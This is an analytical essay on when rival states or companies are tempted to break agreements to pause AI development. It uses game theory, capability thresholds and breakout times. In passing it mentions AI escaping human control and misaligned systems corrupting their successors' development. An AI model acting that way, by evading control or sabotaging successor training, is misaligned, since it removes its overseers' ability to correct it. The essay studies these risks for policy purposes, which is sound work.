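# Capability thresholds and the timing of incentives to break AI restraint agreements

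## What AI restraint agreements ask of rivals, and what a capability threshold is

An AI restraint agreement is a deal between rival states or companies to pause, slow or cap the development of advanced AI. Supporters mostly fear that AI systems could escape human control, or that a rival could use them to dominate everyone else. People who think such a deal would fail usually point to the incentive to cheat, or "defect" in the language of game theory. If the United States stops and China secretly continues, the United States gives up its lead, and China faces the same risk if it stops.

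The strength of that incentive may depend on how advanced AI is. At some points, breaking a deal might win a few months' head start in a product market. Just before a turning point, such as when AI systems become able to do AI research without people, breaking it might win far more, or might be disastrous for the cheater as well. This raises the questions of when the gain from cheating is largest and what happens to a deal that the parties sign early, while nobody knows where the turning point lies.

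### What the parties would limit

Most proposals start with training, the stage at which developers build a model's abilities. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft US–China agreement on this basis. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), so it is one of the stricter proposals. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. Companies had already passed the upper limit by 2025. The Chinese model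 DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

The draft would also require anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to keep them in a monitored facility. It would ban some research too, because better algorithms get more ability from the same computing power. People could keep using existing AI.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests two looser kinds of agreement. One would limit how far capabilities may rise in a given period, and the other would require a developer to have safety measures in place before it continues developing or deploying. The group that wrote the paper includes staff of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics such as Geoffrey Hinton.

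Under a strict agreement, a company can sell its existing models but must not build the next one. A state has to restrain its own agencies and also police its companies. A company can break the agreement by secretly continuing to train, while a state can build a secret data centre or simply not look closely at what a domestic company is doing. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that cheating in practice ranges from private research into ways round the controls to a hidden facility that trains a forbidden model.

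AI companies openly acknowledge the temptation to break such agreements. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous, because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", and adds that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Anthropic is an interested party forecasting its own behavior, but nearly everybody in this debate attaches the same condition.

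### Four outcomes

Two rivals, A and B, can each keep or break the agreement. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) assign payoffs to the four possible outcomes, first according to advocates of racing and then according to their own view. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) The table gives A's payoffs; B's are the mirror image. Only the order of the numbers matters.

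| Outcome | A's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff in a trust problem |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 5 |
| A races while B restrains | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| A restrains while B races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B restrains itself, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they restrained themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to AI companies in July 2026, when many of their employees were asking for a way to slow down.

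In the trust problem, also called a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, each side's first choice is mutual restraint. A still prefers to race if B races, but prefers to restrain itself if B does. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone, but mutual racing is stable too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence has this form because the race is so dangerous for everyone in it.

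The gain from defection is the expected payoff from breaking the deal minus the payoff from keeping it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it is always positive. In the trust problem, it is −2 if B keeps the deal and +1 if B breaks it, so A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If we take these numbers literally, A should keep the deal if it thinks the chance that B will keep it is more than one-third. If the payoff for mutual restraint falls from 5 to 3.5, that chance must be more than two-thirds. *The Manhattan Trap* says its analysis holds even if the preference for mutual restraint is mild. The game is still a trust problem in that case, but A needs much more trust in B to keep the deal.

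Fear of catastrophe changes the game by itself only if the catastrophe threatens a state that races alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the prisoner's dilemma into the trust problem in three steps. They first cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risks, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma because cheating alone still yields 4. They then cut the payoff for racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the winner could really dominate the loser, which leaves A indifferent between cheating and complying when B complies. The trust problem appears only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence would lower the risks. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that any state that races, even alone, accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, and that the loss from a catastrophe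 can exceed the value of winning safely. If that loss is large enough, pausing becomes a stable choice for both sides.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, waiting does not lower the chance of disaster, so the size of the disaster does not affect a player's decision. The disagreement is about whether A's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. It plausibly does under a deal that both sides can check, because B is holding back as well. Without such a deal, A may give up the prize and still face the risk.

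### When cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie offer a simple test. Set the value of mutual restraint at 1. Let V be the value of winning the race, p the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for everyone, and q the chance that whoever cheats first goes on to win. Losing counts as 0, and so does catastrophe. The gain from defection is then

V × (1 − p) × q − 1

and cheating pays when this is positive. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a cheat needs a better than 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, a chance of 56% is enough. And if p is higher than 1 − 1/V, cheating never pays, even for a cheat who is certain to win. (Aarne and Petrie print this last condition as p > 1/V, which looks like a slip, since it agrees with their own formula only when V is 2.)

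The formula is crude because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. As Aarne and Petrie admit, most states would rather lose to other humans than have AI destroy them, and correcting for that makes cheating somewhat more tempting. But the formula does show which factors the temptation to cheat depends on.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of AI capability at which the consequences change abruptly, out of proportion to the progress that led to it. Some models assume that one exists. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), for example, defines AGI as a discontinuous change that brings materially different payoffs from existing AI. This is a reasonable modeling assumption, but it doesn't establish that such a jump exists in reality. The two leading candidates for a threshold are automated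 AI research and decisive military capability.

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers with little human help. Better AI then helps make better AI, and if this loop is strong enough, the result is an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems repeatedly improve their successors. AI companies report that their own AI already speeds up their research, which is a weak form of the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) places the threshold at the point where the loop becomes self-sustaining, so that progress accelerates even if computing power and the number of human researchers do not grow.

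The payoff would jump there because AI could greatly expand a company's research workforce. A leading AI company employs thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems can do the job at expert level, at running costs like those of current systems, one company's chips could supply the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research effort, which they call r. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1, because ideas then get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. Chan and colleagues use figures from Ho and Whitfill, who put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at the current pace would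 then take about five weeks, so a rival ten weeks behind would in effect be two years behind at the current pace.

The jump may be slower than this, or may not happen at all. The data behind r are thin, experiments need computing power that software cannot multiply, and a single large training run can take three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the length of each cycle of the loop as a key quantity. If early cycles take months, capability would at first rise steeply rather than jump, and rivals would have some time to notice.

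The other candidate is decisive military capability, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists ways in which powerful AI might help to provide such a lead: newly designed "wonder weapons", devastating cyberattacks, influence operations and perhaps an end to nuclear deterrence. Deterrence illustrates why the payoff might rise suddenly instead of gradually. A state gains almost everything if it can destroy all of its rival's nuclear missiles, but very little if it can destroy only half, because the rival could retaliate with the rest.

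Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability is decisive. An AI system might let its owner dominate rivals who are fifteen steps behind but be of little use against rivals one step behind, who may also steal the model or sabotage the data centre. If they are right, the size of the lead matters, and no fixed level of capability is decisive on its own. Automated AI research would then matter mainly because it could create a large lead.

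### Advantage and disaster

Both candidates are advantage thresholds, meaning that whoever crosses one first gains a large lead or power over its rivals. A disaster threshold is a level beyond which everyone, including whoever crossed it, faces catastrophe. The usual example is AI that humans can no longer control.

These pull the incentive to cheat in opposite directions. Suppose that winning is worth 1.5, the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the first cheat has a 60% chance of winning. The gain from defection is −0.19, so the deal holds. Now bring an advantage threshold within reach, so that winning is worth 3. The gain jumps to +0.62. If the same step also raises the chance of catastrophe to 50%, the gain falls back to −0.10. (These numbers are invented, but the signs would come out the same for many others.)

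The two kinds of threshold may be close together, or even the same point. Automated AI research could be both, because it could give one side an overwhelming lead and it removes people from work where they might have caught a fault. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems, which pursue aims their makers did not intend, could corrupt the development of their successors.

The incentive to cheat also depends on which threshold comes first. If the disaster threshold comes first, nobody who understands the situation has a reason to race ahead. If the advantage threshold comes first, a government could cheat, win, and stop before disaster, which will attract a government that trusts itself to stop in time. Leaders act on their beliefs about the order, so two governments with different guesses could negotiate the same agreement while one faces a trust problem and the other faces something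 much closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

### Breakout time and response time

Breakout time is the time a violator needs to get from the permitted level of capability to an advantage threshold. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it was central to the 2015 deal with Iran. Response time is the time the other parties need to detect a violation, decide what to do and act.

Suppose a deal freezes AI at some level, and a state that cheats would need ten months in a secret data centre to automate AI research. Its rivals would need four months to notice, two to agree on what they had seen and one to act. That is seven months in total, so they could step in with three months to spare. If better algorithms cut the ten months to five, the same violation would succeed under the same deal, because the rivals would still need seven months to respond.

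In Aarne and Petrie's formula, q is the first cheater's chance of winning. Quick detection keeps it near one half, while a long head start pushes it much higher. If the deal relies only on inspection, every party keeps a large stock of chips that it can use for forbidden work as soon as the deal collapses. This is a compute overhang, computing power that accumulates during a pause and could suddenly speed up progress if the pause ends. Aarne and Petrie also consider chips that automatically block forbidden work. These make cheating harder, but a state that gets around the lock has a bigger advantage than it would have under inspection alone, because its rivals' chips are still locked.

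These calculations require a known threshold. Without one, nobody can say how long a breakout would take or whether a seven-month response would be fast enough. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they set their cap low. They also expect the models that developers could train under the cap to keep improving.

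## Theory: why the temptation to cheat can jump when the threshold is known

Suppose two rivals know where an advantage threshold lies and how far away it is. No court can force either of them to keep a restraint agreement, so the main reason to keep it is that cheating would end it. Game theorists study such situations as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly. The basic rule is that a player loses by cheating if the immediate gain is smaller than the value of the future cooperation it destroys.

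For example, suppose a year of mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, a year of cheating while the other side complies is worth 5, and a year of open racing is worth 1. A side that cheats gains 2 in the first year, but if the other side then races for good, the cheater loses 2 in every later year. The deal can therefore hold if both sides value each year at least half as much as the year before it. Most governments probably would, but this calculation assumes that the payoffs stay the same from year to year, and near a threshold they would not.

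### When the gain varies

Cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high, face a temptation that rises and falls with demand. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, describe N firms that share a market and each earn a profit of π. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market and earns almost Nπ, a gain of (N − 1)π. The others then cut their prices too, which costs the cheat future profits worth K. A firm therefore cheats if

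(N − 1)π > K

In a boom, π rises but K stays the same, because in this model next year's demand doesn't depend on this year's. Suppose two firms each earn 10 in an ordinary year and would each lose 15 in a price war. In an ordinary year, cheating gains a firm 10, which is less than the 15 it would lose. In a boom that doubles profits, cheating gains it 20, which is more than the loss.

The cartel's best response is to lower its price during the boom until each firm earns only 15, so that a firm would gain no more from cheating than it would lose. Cooperation weakens but survives. Rotemberg and Saloner point out that price wars among railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s came when demand was high, although the usual view was that recessions cause them.

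They also consider a cartel with only two options, the full monopoly price or open competition. In this cartel, the price collapses once demand passes a certain level, and the firms cooperate less often than they would if they could adjust their terms. Many proposed AI agreements look more like this second cartel, because they set a fixed limit on training that a party either respects or breaks. The parties could raise the limit when the temptation to cheat grows, but that would bring everyone closer to the threshold and shorten the breakout time. Sharing the income from permitted AI more generously would be a safer way to make compliance attractive.

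The value of future cooperation can also change. *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (Haltiwanger and Harrington, 1991) models firms that can foresee the business cycle. The gain from cheating is still largest in a boom, but firms find it hardest to cooperate in a recession, because they have less future profit to lose. At the same level of demand, prices are lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

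In a business cycle, then, the gain from cheating is largest at one time and the outlook for the agreement is worst at another. Near an advantage threshold, the gain would be largest just when the parties expect the least from the agreement's future, because whoever crosses the threshold may no longer need the agreement.

The temptation to cheat also depends on the strength of the punishment. According to *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, Haltiwanger and Harrington's result can reverse if firms have little production capacity, because their profits during a price war then rise and fall with demand. In AI, the equivalent of capacity is the stock of chips that the other side could use after discovering a violation. A large stock makes the threat to resume racing more credible, but it also makes cheating faster.

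### When power shifts faster than a bargain can

A deal that benefits both sides can fail because one of them will later have reason to break it. This is a commitment problem, and the standard account is Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so there should always be some bargain that both sides prefer to fighting. But if one state is growing stronger, it can't credibly promise to respect today's bargain once it has the power to demand a better one. Its rival may therefore attack while it still can. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, and need not expect to be attacked. In 1914, for example, Russia might have liked to promise Austria-Hungary and Germany that it would not exploit its growing strength in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced such a promise.

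Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same problem in models of coups, civil wars and even party politics, and derived a general condition for it. Let M₁ and M₂ be what each side could secure by using its power now, B the total value of everything that they have to divide, now and in the future, and δ the weight that they give to the next period compared with the present one. Every possible peaceful arrangement breaks down if, at some point along it,

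δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − (M₁ + M₂)

The left-hand term is how much side 1's power grows in one period. The right-hand term is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. When side 1's power grows by more than the surplus, it cannot promise side 2 enough to make waiting worthwhile. In an ordinary repeated game, nobody's power changes, so the condition never holds and patient players can always cooperate.

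*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) applies this to war. If both states are patient and war destroys a fraction d of what they are fighting over, bargaining fails when one side's chance of victory rises by more than d/(1 − d) in a single period. For example, if war destroys 20% of the value, the limit is a rise of 25 percentage points.

Suppose that advanced AI would raise one side's chance of victory by 40 percentage points. If the increase comes in four steps of 10 points, no single step is near the limit, and the rising side has time to offer concessions along the way. If all 40 points come at once, it has no time to do so, and the bargain fails. A capability threshold is dangerous for an agreement because it can compress into one period a shift that would otherwise take several. Here it makes sense to measure a period by how long the other parties need to respond. If they need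 six months, a shift that takes five months is a single step for them.

Powell's condition is sufficient for a breakdown but not necessary. A very patient state might still fight over a gradual decline if it expected the total loss to be large enough.

Powell also considers two states bargaining over territory. They never fight if each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly, but they may fight if one strip of land contains a mountain pass that changes the odds abruptly. The jump again has to exceed d/(1 − d), and Powell doubts that geography often produces one so large. Powell (2004) similarly doubts that economic growth shifts military power fast enough to cause war in this way. A decisive advantage from AI, if such an advantage exists, would easily be large enough.

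Unlike in Fearon's main case, neither side of an AI agreement has to be gaining power on the other for the temptation to cheat to arise. Both could cross the threshold, and each month that A keeps the deal gives B another chance to cheat first. Powell shows that an advantage from striking first has much the same effect as a shift in power. Suppose fighting destroys a share d of what is at stake, and going first adds f to a state's chance of victory while going second subtracts f. No peaceful division is stable when 2f is greater than d/(1 − d). If fighting destroys 20%, this happens when going first raises an even chance of victory to more than 62.5%.

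Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to an open gunfight. Repeating the game doesn't help them, because the one who is killed cannot retaliate in the next round. A decisive AI advantage would weaken the threat of future punishment in the same way.

Fearon doubts that states often face such an extreme case. Even in July 1914, when European leaders exaggerated the value of striking first, they didn't conclude that war was inevitable whatever they agreed. More often, first-strike advantages shrink the range of workable deals, making other disputes harder to settle. A rising state can also limit its new strength to avoid an attack, as European powers did when they let rivals make compensating territorial gains. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests a modern version, a superintelligent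 AI that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. Rivals would need a way to check that it would refuse.

### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers and comes from none of these works. Keep the payoffs of 3, 5 and 1, but let them stand for the whole outcome and not for a single year. Mutual restraint is worth 3. Cheating is worth 5 if the cheat reaches the advantage threshold before the others stop it. If they catch it in time, the deal collapses into a race worth 1. When the chance of success is s, the gain from defection is

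5s + 1(1 − s) − 3 = 4s − 2

so cheating pays if the chance of success is above 50%.

That chance depends on the breakout time, d months. Suppose first that inspectors find and stop a violation at a hazard rate of 0.1 per month, so a cheat who hasn't yet been caught always has roughly a 10% chance of being caught in the next month. The chance of staying hidden for d months is then exp(−0.1d), and the gain is 4exp(−0.1d) − 2.

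Next, suppose that the others always need exactly six months to find and stop a violation. A cheat then succeeds if and only if its breakout time is shorter than six months.

Finally, suppose there is no threshold. Detection again has a hazard rate of 0.1, and each month of undetected lead is worth an extra 0.1. A cheat stays hidden for ten months on average, gains 1 from the lead and then gets 1 from the race. Cheating is therefore worth 2, compared with 3 for keeping the deal.

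| Breakout time | Gain with detection at 0.1 per month | Gain with a fixed six-month response | Gain with no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | −1.64 | −2 | −1 |
| 12 months | −0.80 | −2 | −1 |
| 6 months | +0.20 | jumps from −2 to +2 | −1 |
| 1 month | +1.62 | +2 | −1 |

(Without a threshold there is no breakout time, so the last column simply gives the same value at every level of capability.)

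The temptation to cheat stays constant as AI advances unless there is a threshold, which makes it rise. The best time to cheat then comes about one response time before AI reaches the threshold, so a government that watched only for the threshold itself would be looking too late.

The pattern of detection determines how sharply the gain from cheating rises. When detection is a matter of luck, the gain climbs gradually and turns positive at a breakout time of 6.9 months, when a cheat has an even chance of staying hidden. The climb gets steeper as the threshold approaches, and a month of progress adds about ten times as much to the gain when the threshold is one month away as when it is 24 months away. When the response takes exactly six months, the whole change happens at once. A realistic case would lie in between. If the response time is normally distributed with a mean of six months and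 a standard deviation of one month, the gain is −1.91 at a breakout time of eight months and +1.91 at four.

Better detection shortens the dangerous period. At a hazard rate of 0.2 per month, the break-even point moves from 6.9 months to 3.5. Punishment also shortens it. If sanctions or sabotage lower the payoff of a failed cheat from 1 to −3, the break-even point moves to 2.9 months. A bigger prize lengthens the period. If successful cheating is worth 9, a 25% chance of success is enough to make cheating worthwhile, and the break-even point moves to 13.9 months.

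The example leaves out any disaster that would also harm the side that cheats. It assumes that each side expects the other to keep the deal up to the threshold.

### Close rivals and distant ones

The temptation also depends on how far apart the rivals are. Economists have studied this in patent races, where the first firm to make an invention takes most of the reward. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, starts with a race in which the firm with more research experience always has the better chance of a discovery. If the prize is too small to cover the costs of two firms racing to the end, the follower drops out at once, even if it is only slightly behind. The firms work this out by backward induction, reasoning from the end of the game to the present. The leader will be first to reach the point where staying in is profitable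 whatever the rival does. The follower would have to quit then, so it has no reason to spend money now.

The follower behaves differently if it can overtake. When research has two stages, a firm that is behind may finish the first stage early and jump ahead. A follower may also catch up if the leader learns of its progress only after a delay. In such races, firms compete hard while they are nearly level, and one gives up once it is far behind. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) similarly finds that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds that both firms in a two-stage race work harder if the follower catches up. In a laboratory experiment by Kassab and Xie (2025), players who were level made the most effort and followers made the least.

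The toughest competition may therefore come well before the finish. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) analyzes another model, in which the eventual winner often behaves as if it had no rival, and competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all.

If AI races work in a similar way, secret progress is worth most to states or companies that are a few months apart. A country two years behind gains little from three months of secret progress. Automated AI research could change that, because it resembles the first stage of a two-stage race. A country that was behind but automated its research first could overtake the leader, so a nearby threshold may tempt countries that would otherwise have given up. They would be more tempted if cheating took a long time to detect.

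Closeness can also reduce the temptation to cheat, because two nearly equal rivals that would fight an expensive race both have more to lose if a deal collapses. A leader with a big advantage may expect to do almost as well in a race as under the deal, so the threat of a race barely restrains it. The comparison with patents is limited because a firm that falls behind can leave the market, but a state that expects to lose an AI race has to live with the winner. It may turn to sabotage or a preventive attack, the use of force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

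### How an agreement can unravel from its end

Backward induction also threatens any deal with a known end. Suppose that, in the earlier example of yearly payoffs, a party that complies while the other cheats gets 0. Both sides know that the deal will end after year ten, because one of them will then reach the threshold. In year ten there is no future cooperation to protect, so both cheat. Since they will cheat in year ten whatever happens, there is nothing to protect in year nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Rotemberg and Saloner make the same point about firms, which treat today's decision as if it were the only one when they expect no future profit whether they cooperate or not.

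Few governments would reason this strictly, and players in laboratory games usually cooperate until much closer to the end. But a deal can also unravel partway. In the worked example, keeping the deal was worth 3 because it was certain to last. Suppose instead that both sides think the deal has probability h of surviving the approach to the threshold, and expect a race worth 1 if it fails. Keeping the deal is then worth only 1 + 2h, and the gain from defecting is 4exp(−0.1d) − 2h.

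If both sides are sure the deal will survive, cheating still becomes worthwhile 6.9 months before the threshold. If they give the deal a 50% chance, that rises to 13.9 months, and if they give it 25%, to 20.8 months. Each side knows the other can do this calculation, so a loss of confidence that makes cheating attractive earlier also gives both sides good reason to lose more confidence. The threshold could therefore cause an agreement to collapse long before anyone is close to it.

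Agreements unravel this way only if the final year is a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust problem, neither side wants to cheat in year ten if it expects the other to comply, so the unravelling never starts. Backward induction can even support restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both. Beyond some level of technology, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too, because further progress adds too little profit for the extra risk. Each firm knows that if it stops at that level, the other will see this and follow, so neither goes further. But if news of a stop travels too slowly, another possible outcome is a race in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

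### Does the end of the game make a pause impossible?

The forum essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* draws the most pessimistic conclusion from this theory. Its author argues that cooperation in repeated games depends on the prospect of future rounds, but the first party to build superintelligence could end the game by gaining permanent control. Each party would therefore race first, however dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. In the essay's mathematical version, cooperation requires a positive probability that the game never ends. As computing power grows and more developers join in, the chance that somebody crosses the threshold in a given period doesn't shrink towards zero, so the game is certain to end eventually.

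That condition is too strict. Suppose the game has a 10% chance of ending each year for reasons outside the players' control. It will certainly end at some point, but there is always a 90% chance of another year. Players who don't otherwise discount the future then value next year 90% as much as this one, far above the 50% that the yearly example requires. A known last round causes cooperation to unravel, but cooperation can survive a certain end if nobody knows when it will come.

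The author partly accepts this in a note, allowing for games that end by accident, but adds that the AI race would end because a player chose to win it. This argument is much better, and is essentially the gunslinger problem. But a player can't simply choose to win. In the worked example, a party that starts to cheat 24 months before the threshold has a 9% chance of success. The argument applies fully only when the breakout time is short compared with the response time.

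The possibility of a shared disaster also weakens the case for cheating. One commenter on the essay objects that AI itself could be the winner, and that a pause might make this less likely by giving people time to learn to manage the technology. The author replies that the case for cheating holds even for people who take extinction seriously, based on minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. On this view, the worst regret from pausing is permanent subordination to a rival that cheated, while the worst regret from cheating is a limited penalty for getting caught.

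But this leaves out the case in which the cheater succeeds and its AI then destroys everyone, including the cheater. If we count that case, cheating may well have the larger regret. The paper acknowledges in a note that the comparison is open to dispute if the penalty is something like a nuclear war.

The parties could also try to avoid a single decisive step. Fearon notes that bargaining over strategic territory leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer of land changes the odds abruptly. If rivals can approach advanced AI in small steps that each can see, match and if necessary reverse, no single step has to decide the contest. The same commenter suggests leaving the most advanced chip factories and the largest data centres unbuilt. A party that cheated would then have to build them first, which would take time and be hard to hide.

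The author has two answers to this. The first is that a pause would select for recklessness, because the parties most willing to break it would probably be those that care least about safety. This seems right, and it means that even a danger everyone shares may not deter the party most likely to cheat. The second is that a better algorithm might let a cheater cross the threshold with permitted hardware. But a state counting on a breakthrough it hasn't made yet doesn't know its own breakout time either.

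## Theory: what an unknown threshold does to agreements made early

A government considering cheating will not know its breakout time exactly. It might estimate that it needs a year in a secret data centre to reach the threshold, but recognise that it could take six months or two years. This uncertainty affects when cheating is worthwhile, which agreements rivals can reach early on, and whether one might attack the other.

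### The worked example with an uncertain threshold

The payoffs are the invented ones from the worked example: 3 for mutual restraint, 5 for successful cheating and 1 for failed cheating. The other parties again need exactly six months to find and stop a violation, so cheating succeeds if breakout takes less than six months. But the breakout time now follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the government's best estimate. The standard deviation measures the width of the curve, and the true figure lies within one standard deviation of the estimate about two-thirds of the time. A wide curve includes some negative breakout times, which we can treat as cases where almost no further work is needed.

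If the best estimate is m months and the standard deviation is σ, the chance of success is

Φ((6 − m)/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

| Best estimate of breakout time | Standard deviation of 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.1% | 16% | 31% |
| 6 months | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 months | 93% | 69% | 60% |

When a government is unsure where the threshold lies, its chance of cheating successfully rises more gradually as it gets closer. If it knows its breakout time to within a couple of months, moving from 12 months away to three raises its chance of success from almost nothing to near certainty. If the standard deviation of its estimate is 12 months, the same progress only raises the chance from 31% to 60%. Uncertainty therefore makes cheating more tempting far from the threshold and less tempting close to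 it.

The size of the prize determines which of these effects matters. The next table shows the gain from defection for three prizes, with narrow uncertainty (a standard deviation of 2 months) and wide uncertainty (12 months).

| Value of successful cheating | Chance of success needed | 12 months away, narrow | 12 months away, wide | 3 months away, narrow | 3 months away, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
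| 3.5 | 80% | −2.00 | −1.23 | +0.33 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 50% | −1.99 | −0.77 | +1.73 | +0.39 |
| 9 | 25% | −1.99 | +0.47 | +5.47 | +2.79 |

With a prize of 9, cheating is worthwhile if it has at least a 25% chance of success, so wide uncertainty about when the threshold will arrive makes cheating worthwhile even a year before the expected date. With a prize of 3.5, the chance must be at least 80%, and wide uncertainty deters cheating even three months before that date.

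With the large prize, cheating becomes worthwhile 7.3 months before the expected threshold if uncertainty is narrow and 14.1 months before it if uncertainty is wide. With the small prize, it becomes worthwhile 4.3 months before the expected threshold if uncertainty is narrow, and is not worthwhile at any distance if uncertainty is wide. With a prize of 5, it becomes worthwhile at six months in both cases. In general, wider uncertainty makes the incentive to cheat appear earlier if cheating is worth trying at worse than even odds, and later if it needs better than even odds.

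People who believe AI could give one side a decisive advantage should expect uncertainty to weaken an early agreement, because the prize would be very large. But a shared danger lowers the prize's expected value. If a cheat who wins the prize of 9 also faces a 50% chance of a catastrophe worth 0, success is worth 4.5 on average. The cheat then needs a 57% chance of success for cheating to be worthwhile, and uncertainty slightly favours restraint.

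### Why a long future makes terms harder to settle

Rivals have to settle the terms of an agreement before they can keep it. Parties to an AI pause would probably disagree about where to set the cap, how many chips each side may run and who may inspect what. Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that nearly all international cooperation involves a bargaining problem followed by an enforcement problem, and builds a model that includes both.

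In the bargaining stage, two states each hold out for the version of the deal they prefer, and both go without a deal until one gives in. In the enforcement stage, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a violation goes unnoticed for a time Δ. Once a state notices that the other has cheated, cooperation ends for good. Let z be a state's yearly payoff from the deal, a its yearly payoff from undetected cheating, c its yearly cost if cooperation ends and r the rate at which it discounts the future. The state keeps the deal if

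rΔ ≤ ln((a + c)/(a − z))

Patient states have a low discount rate r, so they can keep a deal even when detection is slow. But patience also gives them a reason to hold out for better terms, because the benefits will last for decades and the loss from another year without a deal is small in comparison.

In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is 20% better for a state than the worse one, and both states discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest outcome the model allows, they reach agreement within a year 63% of the time, and the average wait is one year. If they discount the future by only 2% a year, the model's formula gives an average wait of five years.

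This result depends partly on the assumption that only two versions of the deal are possible. If states can compromise between the two, bargaining theory gives no clear answer. Long delays can still occur because a state may hold out to show that it can manage without a deal.

Fearon thinks American policy in the 1950s fits the model. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles knew that the arms race was expensive but expected the Soviets to back down first. A country that leads in AI and expects its lead to grow could use the same reasoning to refuse an early pause.

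An unknown threshold shortens the time for which the parties can expect an agreement to matter. Suppose both states discount the future by 2% a year, but also think there is a hazard rate of 18% a year that somebody crosses the threshold and makes the agreement irrelevant. If each side thinks both are equally likely to be the one to cross, this has roughly the same effect as a discount rate of 20%. In Fearon's example, the average wait for a deal then falls from five years to six months. But the parties also find it harder to comply, because the longest detection delay that the deal can survive falls by nine-tenths.

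### Signing before anyone knows who will lead

An early deal can also be easier to reach when neither side knows who will win the race. In the worked example, an open race is worth 1 to each side. That could be the average of 3.5 for the winner and −1.5 for the loser. While neither side knows which it will be, both expect 1 from racing and accept an equal deal worth 3 each. Once A is clearly ahead, it expects 3.5 from racing and wants more than 3 to hold back.

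A deal is still possible at that point, because the two sides share 6 if they restrain themselves and only 2 if they race. But the terms now have to favour A. In Fearon's model, lopsided deals between equally powerful states are harder to enforce than even ones, because the side with worse terms has more reason to cheat. The weaker side may accept such terms anyway if a collapse would hurt it badly.

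The United States and China are no longer completely ignorant of which of them is ahead. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that the United States has several advantages in AI development and that a small lead could compound into a large one. An early agreement would therefore be between a leader and a follower, although neither can be sure that the order will last.

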